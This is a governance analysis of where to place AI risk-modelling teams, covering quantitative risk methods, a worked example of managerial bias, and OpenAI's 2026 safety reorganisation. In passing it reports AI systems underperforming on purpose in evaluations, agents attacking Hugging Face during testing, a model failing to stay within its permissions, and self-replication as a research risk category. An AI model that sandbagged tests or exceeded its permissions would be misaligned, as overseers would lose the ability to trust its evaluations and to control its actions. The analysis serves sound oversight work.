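# Where to place risk-modelling teams inside AI developers and governments

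## What a risk-modelling team produces and what its placement decides

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, employ people to estimate how much harm those systems could cause and how soon. Their work centres on risk models, which are explicit accounts of how a hazard leads to harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe each step is. A risk-modelling team is a group of staff whose main job is to build and update risk models or the forecasts used in them. The nuclear industry has done comparable work since the 1970s, but the field is young in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of established risk-management methods on the most capable AI systems as still comparatively limited. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop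 of 22 experts, found no agreement on what the state of the art is. Even so, developers are already expected to assess severe risks under rules in the European Union and California.

An AI developer can have its risk-modelling team report to the executive responsible for building AI models (the research line) or to someone else in the company. The reporting line is the chain of managers who set the team's work, pay and promotion. A government can put the team in a ministry or in an arm's-length body, which is publicly owned and which ministers fund but do not direct from day to day. Little research measures the effects of these choices inside AI organisations, so the case for one placement over another relies heavily on argument and on evidence from other industries.

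### Evaluations, forecasts and risk models

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Cybench, for instance, is a set of 40 hacking exercises, and by late 2025 the best systems completed more than half of them. That score is evidence for a risk model, but it doesn't estimate harm, which also depends on who wants to attack, how often they try and how well the target defends itself. Jackson and colleagues warn that an assessment without those factors can be too high as well as too low.

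A forecast gives the probability of a future event or capability by a given date, such as a 70% chance that some AI system will complete every Cybench exercise by the end of next year. After that date, anyone can check the outcome, and over time a forecaster builds up a record. Risk models of catastrophe can rarely be checked this way, because the events they describe have not happened.

Decision-makers need different products from this list for different decisions. The decision to start training a new system comes before there is anything to test, so it has to be based on a forecast of the system's capabilities, combined with a risk model that estimates the likely harm at that level of capability.

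The decision to release a model depends on whether its estimated risk is below a risk threshold, a level of risk, set in advance, at which a decision must change. Participants in the workshop thought that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk, since a team can model only a fraction of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound below the threshold does not show that release is acceptable, because the missing scenarios could raise the total risk above it.

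A risk model can be less accurate and still be useful for choosing safeguards. A developer choosing between closer monitoring of accounts and a filter on requests for malware only needs the model to rank the two correctly. Two models with very different estimates of total risk can still give the same ranking.

Emergency planners care more about bad years than average ones, and about how much warning they will get. A forecast can help with the warning, but an average annual loss is little use in planning for a bad year, so they would have to ask for separate work on rare, very large events.

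Jackson and colleagues conclude that the field will need several risk models, because forcing one to answer different questions risks distortion. Placement matters here because a team with a single powerful client will probably build the risk model that answers that client's question, and other users will have to make do with it.

The modellers make none of these decisions. Ziosi and colleagues follow the international standards in separating risk analysis, which works out likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, where someone judges whether the result is acceptable. The modelling team does the analysis, and the evaluation is up to the risk owner, who decides what to do about a risk and answers for the outcome.

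### The SaferAI method

One detailed public procedure for getting from a hazard to a number comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published it in December 2025. (Jackson and colleagues count it as one of two leading proposals, though Murray is also one of their number.) For misuse by attackers the underlying equation is short:

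expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The work lies in filling it in, which takes six steps.

1. **Choose scenarios.** The team lists types of attacker, target and method of attack and combines them. In the hacking case this gives about 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the team keeps those that are plausible, historically common and likely to change with AI. Murray and colleagues concede that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, and defend it on the ground that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

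2. **Split each scenario into steps.** If an attacker must succeed at every step, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step: p₁ × p₂ × p₃ and so on. If either of two independent routes will do, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Finer steps are easier to estimate and show where an attack could be stopped. They also carry a danger, since experts may picture different attacks at different steps, and the combined number may then describe no attack that could actually happen.

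3. **Estimate the baseline.** The team uses incident reports and historical rates to estimate each factor as it would stand without AI, and a specialist reviews the result. In one small trial the team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it was one reviewer.

4. **Pick indicators of AI capability.** For each factor the team selects a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, whose tasks resemble that part of the attack. The benchmark must still be hard enough to tell systems apart, so the team has to replace it once AI systems can do everything in it.

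5. **Elicit estimates of what AI changes.** Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. Here each expert answers questions of the form: if this is the hardest task an AI system can do, how likely is a criminal group with full access to it to complete this step? Experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between. They answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, then answer again.

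6. **Combine the estimates.** The team fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers. A computer draws one value for every factor, works out the loss, and repeats this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The output is a range of possible losses with probabilities attached. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, which keeps one person's views together.

The fifth step takes the most work. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field of harm. Panels can be much larger when the questions are coarser. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who estimated how severe the harm from each type of AI risk would be over five years, once with current practices and once with cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Such estimates help to rank broad areas of risk, but on their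 own they do not show a developer which step of an attack to block.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios and estimates the four factors in the equation for each. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They also include data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline.

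Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, large-firm ransomware and state espionage, which ought to make a reader suspicious. Part of the explanation is who made the estimates. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only ransomware against small firms, which required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model play five experts. The simulated experts' answers suggested that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and their ranges tended to be narrower than the baseline's, which pulled the averages down.

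Human and simulated experts both estimated the risk of ransomware attacks on small firms, using the same risk model structure and benchmarks. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage. They offer the figures so that experts can find exactly where they disagree.

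### A worked example, and where a manager's interest can enter

The figures in this example are invented. Criminals attempt one kind of attack on hospitals 20 times a year. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes £500m of harm. The expected annual loss is 20 × 0.02 × £500m = £200m. A developer is about to release an AI system that would help the attackers, and has promised to hold it back if it adds more than £250m a year to expected losses.

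If the system raises the chance of success to 5%, the expected loss becomes £500m, which is £300m more than without the system, so the developer must hold the system back. If the disputed estimate is one percentage point lower, at 4%, the expected loss is £400m, the increase is £200m, and the release goes ahead.

The dispute may be smaller than it looks. Say the attack has three steps, with chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, which multiply to 2%, and AI helps only with the last. Then 5% overall means that the last step has risen to 25%, and 4% means that it has risen to 20%. Few specialists would claim to know the difference. Other choices move the answer just as far:

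| Assumption | Loss without AI | Loss with AI | Added loss | Over £250m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises success to 5% | £200m | £500m | £300m | Yes |
| AI raises success to 4% | £200m | £400m | £200m | No |
| 4%, but AI also raises attempts from 20 to 25 | £200m | £500m | £300m | Yes |
| 4%, with a second, smaller scenario included | £240m | £500m | £260m | Yes |
| 5%, but success without AI was already 3% | £300m | £500m | £200m | No |

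Now suppose that the team's manager also answers for the release date. This manager can get the result down to £200m without falsifying anything.

The team can drop the second scenario, arguing that it is speculative and that time is short. It can also raise the baseline. A figure of 3% would not be hard to justify, because attackers already use AI and Jackson and colleagues expect it to become steadily harder to observe what attackers would achieve without it.

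The choice of experts can also change the result. Suppose five experts put the chance of success with AI at 3%, 4%, 4%, 5% and 8%. Their average is 4.8%, which gives an added loss of £280m and stops the release. If the team leaves out the expert who said 8%, perhaps because that person knows hospitals better than AI, the average falls to exactly 4%. A similar sensitivity appeared in the SaferAI work, where a long tail of high estimates pulled the average risk above the middle half of the distribution in the human experts' results for small-firm ransomware.

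The wording of results also affects what a busy executive takes from them. "Our central estimate is £280m, above the threshold" and "the range of estimates includes values well below the threshold" can both be true of the same results. Timing may be the least visible influence of all. Workshop participants mostly thought that teams should revise a risk model when the evidence changes substantively, such as when a new evaluation comes in. If that happens a week before release and the manager schedules the revision for the following month, the revised number will come too late to inform the release decision.

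Each of these choices can be reasonably defended, so an outsider would find it hard to tell a biased one from an honest one. Validation, a check of a risk model by people who did not build it, can catch some of the biased choices. The example shows only that self-interest could affect an estimate, and is not evidence that managers at AI developers behave this way. However, Jackson and colleagues point to strong commercial and geopolitical incentives for developers to present their risks at the low end. Self-interest can also push estimates up. An agency that wants a larger budget or new powers has reason to prefer 5% to 4%, and so does a modelling team that fears closure if it finds nothing alarming.

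### The five things placement settles

A risk-modelling team's placement determines who manages it, who funds it, what it may see, who must hear its findings and what it may publish.

Whoever manages the team chooses its questions and judges its staff, so that person has a say in most of the choices in the hospital example. The team may report to one executive but be funded from another's budget. The source of funding matters because risk models go out of date as attackers change their methods, defenders respond, and AI systems become too capable for the benchmarks to measure. If the funder pays to build a risk model but not to maintain it, the model will become outdated even if nobody disputes its findings.

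A team's access to information limits what it can estimate. Jackson and colleagues list records of customer use, threat intelligence and incident databases among the sources from which a team could learn that its assumptions have failed, and developers hold much of the usage data privately. Access to the details of capability evaluations may matter even more. An evaluation can understate what a system can do because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system underperformed on purpose, and a team that receives only the final score cannot judge whether this happened. Murray and colleagues expect that, if a team modelled this possibility explicitly, it would outweigh every other parameter, because the same error affects every scenario at once.

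Who must hear the team is a question of obligation. In the hospital example, it matters a great deal whether the risk owner has to read the estimate before approving the release or can leave it unread in a shared folder. A right to be heard can also bypass the reporting line, so a team inside the research line could still have a standing right to take its results to the board.

Publishing risk estimates lets outsiders test them, but a detailed account of the weakest step in an attack on hospitals would also help attackers. Workshop participants favoured tiered publication, with general findings for the public and detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. They also warned that an organisation may face legal claims if it discloses a risk before it has a fix, so without some protection it has good reason to keep quiet.

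### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies use the three lines model, which divides work between those who take risks, those who oversee and challenge them, and internal auditors who check both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI developers. In its version, the first line is the researchers and product managers who build AI systems and manage the risks that result, under an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who supply expertise and challenge the first line's work. A chief risk officer leads the risk management side and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and, unlike the risk and compliance staff, is independent of management.

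The model does not specify where a risk-modelling team should go. Schuett lists Monte Carlo simulation among the tools that the builders might use to estimate risk, while the second line helps and challenges them. But one could just as easily put the modellers in the second line and have the builders supply them with data.

Critics of the model mainly fault the second line. They say its staff are too close to the people who earn the profits and come to share their appetite for risk, often lack the expertise to contest technical claims, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. This criticism comes largely from finance, but an AI developer has reason to take the point about expertise seriously because few people understand both AI and the relevant field of harm.

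There is little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units.

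## Placing the team inside the research organisation

A developer that treats risk modelling as first-line work will usually put the modellers in the research organisation. OpenAI moved its safety teams there in July 2026, which provides one real case for assessing this placement.

### What closeness to research gives

The simplest argument for placing the team inside research is that it gives the modellers more time. A risk model can take a month to build, so a team that first sees a new system two weeks before release can't finish one. A team inside research can see results during training. If an early version of the system solves hacking exercises that the last forecast put a year away, the modellers can start revising the affected scenarios at once and line up experts before the final version exists.

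Early access matters more as developers speed up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly".

Some harm can also occur before a model is released. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them. A team that joins at the release review is too late to warn of such a danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. A risk model for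 that stage needs to estimate how likely the containment is to fail, and the people who know most about this are in the research organisation.

Modellers who work alongside the researchers also know how an evaluation was run and how hard the testers tried, so the builders will find it harder to dismiss the modellers' objections. This partly answers the complaints that overseers lack technical expertise and see only what the builders show them, but it does nothing to stop overseers from coming to share the builders' appetite for risk.

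Another argument for placing the team inside research is that its findings can have more influence early in a project, when they can still change the training data, the test environment or an unannounced launch date. A week before launch, acting on the same finding would mean breaking a promise to customers. Chen used this argument for the July change, telling Wired that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He was defending his own decision, and the new structure had barely started, so he was describing benefits he expected.

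### The conflict of interest

The executive who can give the team early access also controls its pay and answers for the schedule that its findings could delay. The hospital example showed how such a manager could lower an estimate. Staff may also play down a risk without being asked, for example by calling a scenario speculative, if they know that their boss's success that year depends on a launch.

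Placing the risk modellers under the head of research also changes who settles disagreements. If the modellers want to hold a system back and the builders want to release it, the head of research can decide the matter without anyone more senior learning that the two groups disagreed. If they reported to different executives, they might have to make their cases to the chief executive, who may be the first person above both.

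Under the July structure, OpenAI's safety teams report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to Chen. The newsletter writer aidatumpoint argued in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* that this structure matters more than the exact number of senior safety staff who have left. One argument for the structure is that Glaese was already head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), so she already had experience in safety. An executive responsible for both safety and research also can't treat a serious incident as another department's failure. That helps only if the company judges her as strictly on safety as on models delivered, but a missed launch is much easier to see than a slight increase in the risk of catastrophe.

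A developer can reduce the conflict by letting the team report its findings without going through the research management line. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety, asked OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to remove the leadership's power to override the group. That would give the group's advice more force, but it would not help much if someone in the research line had already softened the analysis that the group works from.

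### One central team or specialists in several

Whether to have a single team and whom it reports to are separate decisions. A developer could keep one central team inside research, or put specialists in subjects such as biology or hacking in the teams that work on those subjects.

Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) describes how OpenAI, Google and Meta all defended reorganisations by arguing that safety work does better spread throughout a company than in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. For risk modelling, the companies have a point. A biologist who works beside the people testing models on biology will notice sooner when a benchmark has become too easy, and knowing how to model an outbreak is of little use for modelling ransomware.

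The disadvantages appear when someone needs the total. Suppose the developer with the £250m threshold is assessing a new system, and its hacking specialist estimates an added loss of £120m, its biology specialist £90m and its specialist on AI that improves itself £70m (all invented figures). Each estimate is far below the threshold, but together they come to £280m, so the developer should hold the system back. Nobody will know this unless someone has the job of adding up the estimates.

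Adding up the specialists' risk estimates requires a common method. If the biology specialist gives the probability of an outbreak that kills more than a thousand people, and the self-improvement specialist gives a rating of "medium", the two can't be added. Even estimates in pounds may not be comparable if one specialist uses the mean of the experts' answers and another uses the median.

Other risks involve more than one subject. Say the biology specialist assumes that a criminal who orders dangerous genetic material has a 5% chance of getting past the supplier's checks. The hacking specialist knows that the new system could help someone break into the supplier's records, and would have put the chance at 20%, but is modelling ransomware and has no reason to mention it. If nothing else in the scenario changes, the risk is four times the biology model's estimate.

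An error that affects every subject, such as failing to notice that an AI system is deliberately underperforming in tests, is even harder to catch for someone who works on only one subject. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's framework has "tracked" categories for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also has "research" categories, which include deliberate underperformance, systems that copy themselves without permission, and ways around safety mechanisms. A developer with one specialist for each tracked category has no obvious person to assign the research categories to, although the problems in them could make any of the tracked risks worse.

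Spreading risk modellers across separate teams is a particular problem for planners who care about very bad years. Expected losses add up correctly whether or not the underlying events are connected, but the chance of a very bad year depends heavily on those connections. A single hole in a developer's safeguards could let both hackers and would-be poisoners through in the same month. Three modellers working separately could each estimate their own expected losses correctly and still miss that connection.

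A compromise is to leave the specialists with their subjects and make a small central group responsible for the common method, the shared assumptions and the total risk estimate. This works only if the central group has the right to see the specialists' underlying estimates and send them back for revision, since otherwise it could only compile their three reports.

### OpenAI's safety teams before July 2026

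OpenAI once had something close to a central risk-modelling team. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, formed a dedicated Preparedness team alongside the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The framework covered tracking, evaluating, forecasting and reducing catastrophic risks. The team also designed ways to contain the risks it assessed, so it was never purely a modelling team.

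Over roughly the next two years, OpenAI closed three other groups. Superalignment, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, closed in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of the computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI next closed AGI Readiness, named for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work). Mission Alignment followed in February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*.

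Commentators often group these closures with the Preparedness dispute as one trend. The closures provide little evidence about where to put risk modellers, because Superalignment, at least, did a different kind of work. However, OpenAI gave closer integration with research as its reason for closing a safety team two years before Chen gave it as a reason for moving the rest.

OpenAI faced complaints about rushed safety testing and unclear responsibility even while its Preparedness team was still a separate unit. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* discussed the team's work and relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI called its practices "really rigorous" and suggested that the description was unfair. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that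 "I could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it.

### The July reorganisation and the Preparedness dispute

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving and that the company was merging safety with research under Glaese. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Heidecke's work had included the preparedness evaluations, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), so the change affected the risk modellers as well as the people who build safeguards. Stan also says this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If that is right, the earlier merger either did not last or was only partial.

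Chen's memo gave coordination as the reason. He wrote that, with faster training and shorter release cycles, OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". This is a real problem, and putting both groups under one manager is a common way to deal with it. But shorter cycles also make the conflict of interest more serious, because a two-week delay to revise a risk model takes up a larger share of a shorter cycle.

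In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and moved responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI described the changes as "streamlining" before its planned stock-market flotation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February, and he stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

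OpenAI denied the central claim of the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain as head of safety. Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) had repeated the Financial Times account. A day later, Constantin added the denial and admitted that her outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

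The two sides disagree about whether the team still exists. They agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject between senior people, and nobody has contested OpenAI's statement that those people report to the head of safety. If the July structure still applied in August, the subject leads reported to Jain, who reported to Glaese, who reported to Chen. It is less clear whether anyone lost their job, since Engadget wrote of staff cuts but Constantin found that nobody appeared to have lost one.

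The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a team. Three leads and their staff under one head could be called a team, or what remains after a company splits one up. In judging the placement, it matters more whether anyone under Jain has the job of combining the three estimates, and whether the leads use the same method. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. OpenAI's reply partly answers this by naming one person above all three leads, but a head of safety with many other duties won't combine the risk models herself. The three subjects in the reply are also exactly the framework's tracked categories. The reply does not indicate who is responsible for deliberate underperformance in tests and the other research categories, though little can be inferred from a two-sentence press statement.

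### How the two readings fare against later events

If OpenAI is right that closeness to research gives safety findings more force, we would expect those findings to delay or change projects after July. Critics would expect launches to go ahead on time and problems to be revealed by outsiders or people who leave.

The Hugging Face attack does not help to decide between them. It came within days of Wired's report, too soon for the new reporting lines to have caused it. If anything, it counts against the older arrangement, since the Preparedness team was still in place. The same is largely true of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack, but no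 court has tested these allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

Events from August onwards are more useful, and several reflect well on OpenAI. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a system learns from rewards, and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In late September it made a bigger decision and dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.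 OpenAI wrote in November that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

By December OpenAI was saying that its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company had a reason to stress this, since it was arguing for common standards that would also bind its rivals. Still, it shelved its next model, which a research organisation that simply buried bad news would not have done. Critics who expected OpenAI to bury bad news should change their minds at least a little.

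The tests found that a model misbehaved but did not estimate how much harm it would cause. The decision to shelve the model therefore shows that test results could stop a release, but it is much weaker evidence that a risk model could. It is also unclear who made the decision. It could have come up through Jain and Glaese, as Chen intended, or down from a chief executive who had spent the summer answering questions about rogue agents.

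The pressure of that summer weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that the new placement works, and a company with a well-placed team would have shelved the model with a probability of 90%. If a company with a badly placed team would normally have done so with a probability of only 20%, the shelving would raise the reader's confidence to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. After a public disaster, though, even the second company might shelve the model with a probability of 70%, and the reader's confidence would rise only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. These probabilities are invented, but 70% does not seem far-fetched, given that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. Anthropic said that its decision had nothing to do with any safety incidents. Even so, one company's reporting lines explain less of its slowdown when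 a rival slows down at around the same time.

Some later events look worse for OpenAI. In early October it dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on sensitive information. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, says he learned in a meeting with the head of safety that the company no longer trusted him.

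An outsider can't tell who is right about the dismissals. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote that Balesni had checked with his reporting line while he worked with outside groups, and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If those colleagues are afraid, that matters for risk modelling whatever the reason for the dismissals, because people who fear for their jobs will be slower to put forward a high estimate. But managers outside research can dismiss people too, so this is at most weak evidence against placing the team in the research line.

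David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also quit. He wrote that the company's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The speed made him doubt that the work could be careful enough. Chen seems to agree with him about the speed, but took it as a reason to bring safety into research. Robinson blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, and a new reporting line would not necessarily fix the culture.

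The OpenAI case does not show whether the research line is a good place for modellers, and more news from the company probably won't either, because OpenAI changed too much at once. Besides the reporting lines, it changed its safety rules, the isolation of its training systems and the evidence it requires before a model moves forward. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements, signed by November, that give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. OpenAI also lost experienced people over the same months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports the July exit of Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. Any improvement or decline after July could have come from any of these changes.

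There is also no way to know what would have happened if OpenAI had kept its old structure. Outsiders see launches, delays, incidents and resignations, but not the most important results, which are whether the estimates became less accurate and whether executives heard them later than before. A better test would follow several developers over some years and compare when each team first saw a new system and how its estimates changed as they were passed up to executives. Developers would have to open their internal records to make this possible.

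### Signs that the placement is failing

Someone inside a developer can look at those records now. The signs below rest mostly on argument, with some help from the OpenAI case.

Late access is the easiest problem to check for, because it shows up in dates. For each new system, the developer can record when researchers first had results that bear on a risk model, when the modellers saw those results, and when the company fixed the launch date. If the modellers sit in the research line, the first two dates should be close together and well before the third. If they regularly see results only after the launch date is fixed, the developer has taken on the conflict of interest without getting the early access meant to justify it. A testing period that shrinks from one launch to the next is an earlier warning of this problem.

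An organisation can check whether managers soften findings by keeping the team's first complete draft and comparing it with the version executives received. Some changes will correct mistakes, so the direction of the changes is better evidence of softening than their number. If honest corrections were equally likely to raise or lower an estimate, ten in a row would all lower it only about once in a thousand times. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a team that always starts from cautious assumptions, but it should be recorded. Estimates that fall just under the threshold at launch after launch are similarly suspicious. Wording and placement need a separate check, because a manager can leave every number unchanged but move the most important one from the first page to an appendix.

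Comparing drafts won't show whether staff lowered their own estimates before writing anything down. One way to check is to ask the modellers privately for their estimates and compare them with the official figure. Much higher private estimates suggest that people are writing what they think their manager wants.

One way to test whether anyone is responsible for the total risk is to ask three people who signs the combined estimate: the head of safety, one of the subject leads and the executive in charge of the launch. If they name different people, or each names one of the others, or they name a committee that has only ever seen the subjects one at a time, then nobody is responsible for it. Such a developer may have good work on biology and hacking and still be unable to say whether a release is below the developer's own risk threshold.

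Finally, a developer should count the disagreements that were escalated past the head of research. Modellers and builders who are doing their jobs will sometimes disagree about a launch, and some of those disputes should reach the chief executive or the board. If none does in a year of frequent launches, someone in the research line is probably deciding what the people above them hear, though the two groups may have settled every dispute on its merits. Optional reviews make such filtering easier. In OpenAI's November account, safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. A developer with a similar rule should check who decides when a review takes place, and how often the research line has requested one that it expected to lose.

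## Placing the team outside the research organisation

A developer can avoid the research line's conflict of interest by having its risk modellers report to someone outside research. The main options are a chief risk officer, a committee of the board, and an internal institute that publishes its findings. All three separate the modellers somewhat from the people who know most about the next system.

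| Placement | Who receives the findings | Who can overrule them | What access suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | The risk owner, the chief executive and the board's risk committee | The chief executive | Early results, and informal knowledge of how the tests went |
| Board committee | Directors first, then executives | The full board | Daily contact with the builders, and quick answers between meetings |
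| Publishing institute | The public, and anyone inside who chooses to read them | Whoever approves publication; on releases there may be nothing to overrule | Confidential details of unreleased models |

These are the likely defaults, but a developer can change any of them by rule. For instance, it could give an institute the right to comment on every release.

### Under a chief risk officer

In Schuett's version of the three lines model, a single executive in charge of research or products should ideally own the risks from AI, because splitting ownership dilutes responsibility. The chief risk officer is responsible for making sure that someone identifies the hazards, estimates them and acts on the estimates. If the modellers work for the risk officer, the head of research can't set their pay but can still dispute their figures.

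The officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Reporting to the chief executive gets the officer into the meetings where the company decides on launches, and it helps when the research organisation is slow to hand over data. The line to the risk committee matters most when the chief executive is the one who wants to launch.

In the hospital example, the modellers estimate an added loss of £280m, above the £250m threshold, and the head of research says that the expert with the highest estimate should never have been on the panel. The chief executive sides with the head of research and approves the release. If the risk officer reported only to the chief executive, the matter would end there. An officer who also reports to the committee can tell the directors that the company has exceeded its own threshold. The chief executive can still overrule the modellers,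 but has to expect questions about it.

This design works only if the chief executive can't easily remove the risk officer. A developer that copies it has to decide who hires and dismisses the officer. Requiring the committee's consent to a dismissal probably protects the officer more than adding a reporting line does.

The company also has to decide whether the risk officer may block a release. Schuett puts lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for the company's compliance with the law, and in the second line if they only advise. By the same reasoning, a risk officer with a veto is one of the people who decide on releases. The veto gives the modellers' findings more influence, but the officer then shares the blame for every delay, and somebody else has to challenge those decisions.

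When Schuett wrote, large technology companies already had risk departments, but these dealt mostly with business risks such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. He favours widening their remit, because a separate AI risk team could blur who is responsible. In the hospital example, however, the losses fall on hospitals and their patients. A department used to counting the company's own losses might record this risk as a 2% chance of a £100m legal settlement, or £2m, when the expected harm to the public is £200m or more. Risk modellers placed in such a department would need written instructions to estimate harm to everyone.

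Schuett also advises against giving oversight duties to existing safety, policy or governance teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. That may be right, but many of the people who can model AI risks work on those teams, so the risk officer will have to recruit from them. Once the recruits move, their knowledge of how the testers work starts to go out of date.

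Secondments are one way to slow this down. A modeller could spend three months of each year working with the testers while the risk officer still set the modeller's pay and judged their work. The team could also have a written right to see raw evaluation results on the same day the researchers do. Nobody seems to have tested either measure at an AI developer, and both depend on the head of research cooperating when a launch is close.

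### Risk officers and review bodies at AI developers

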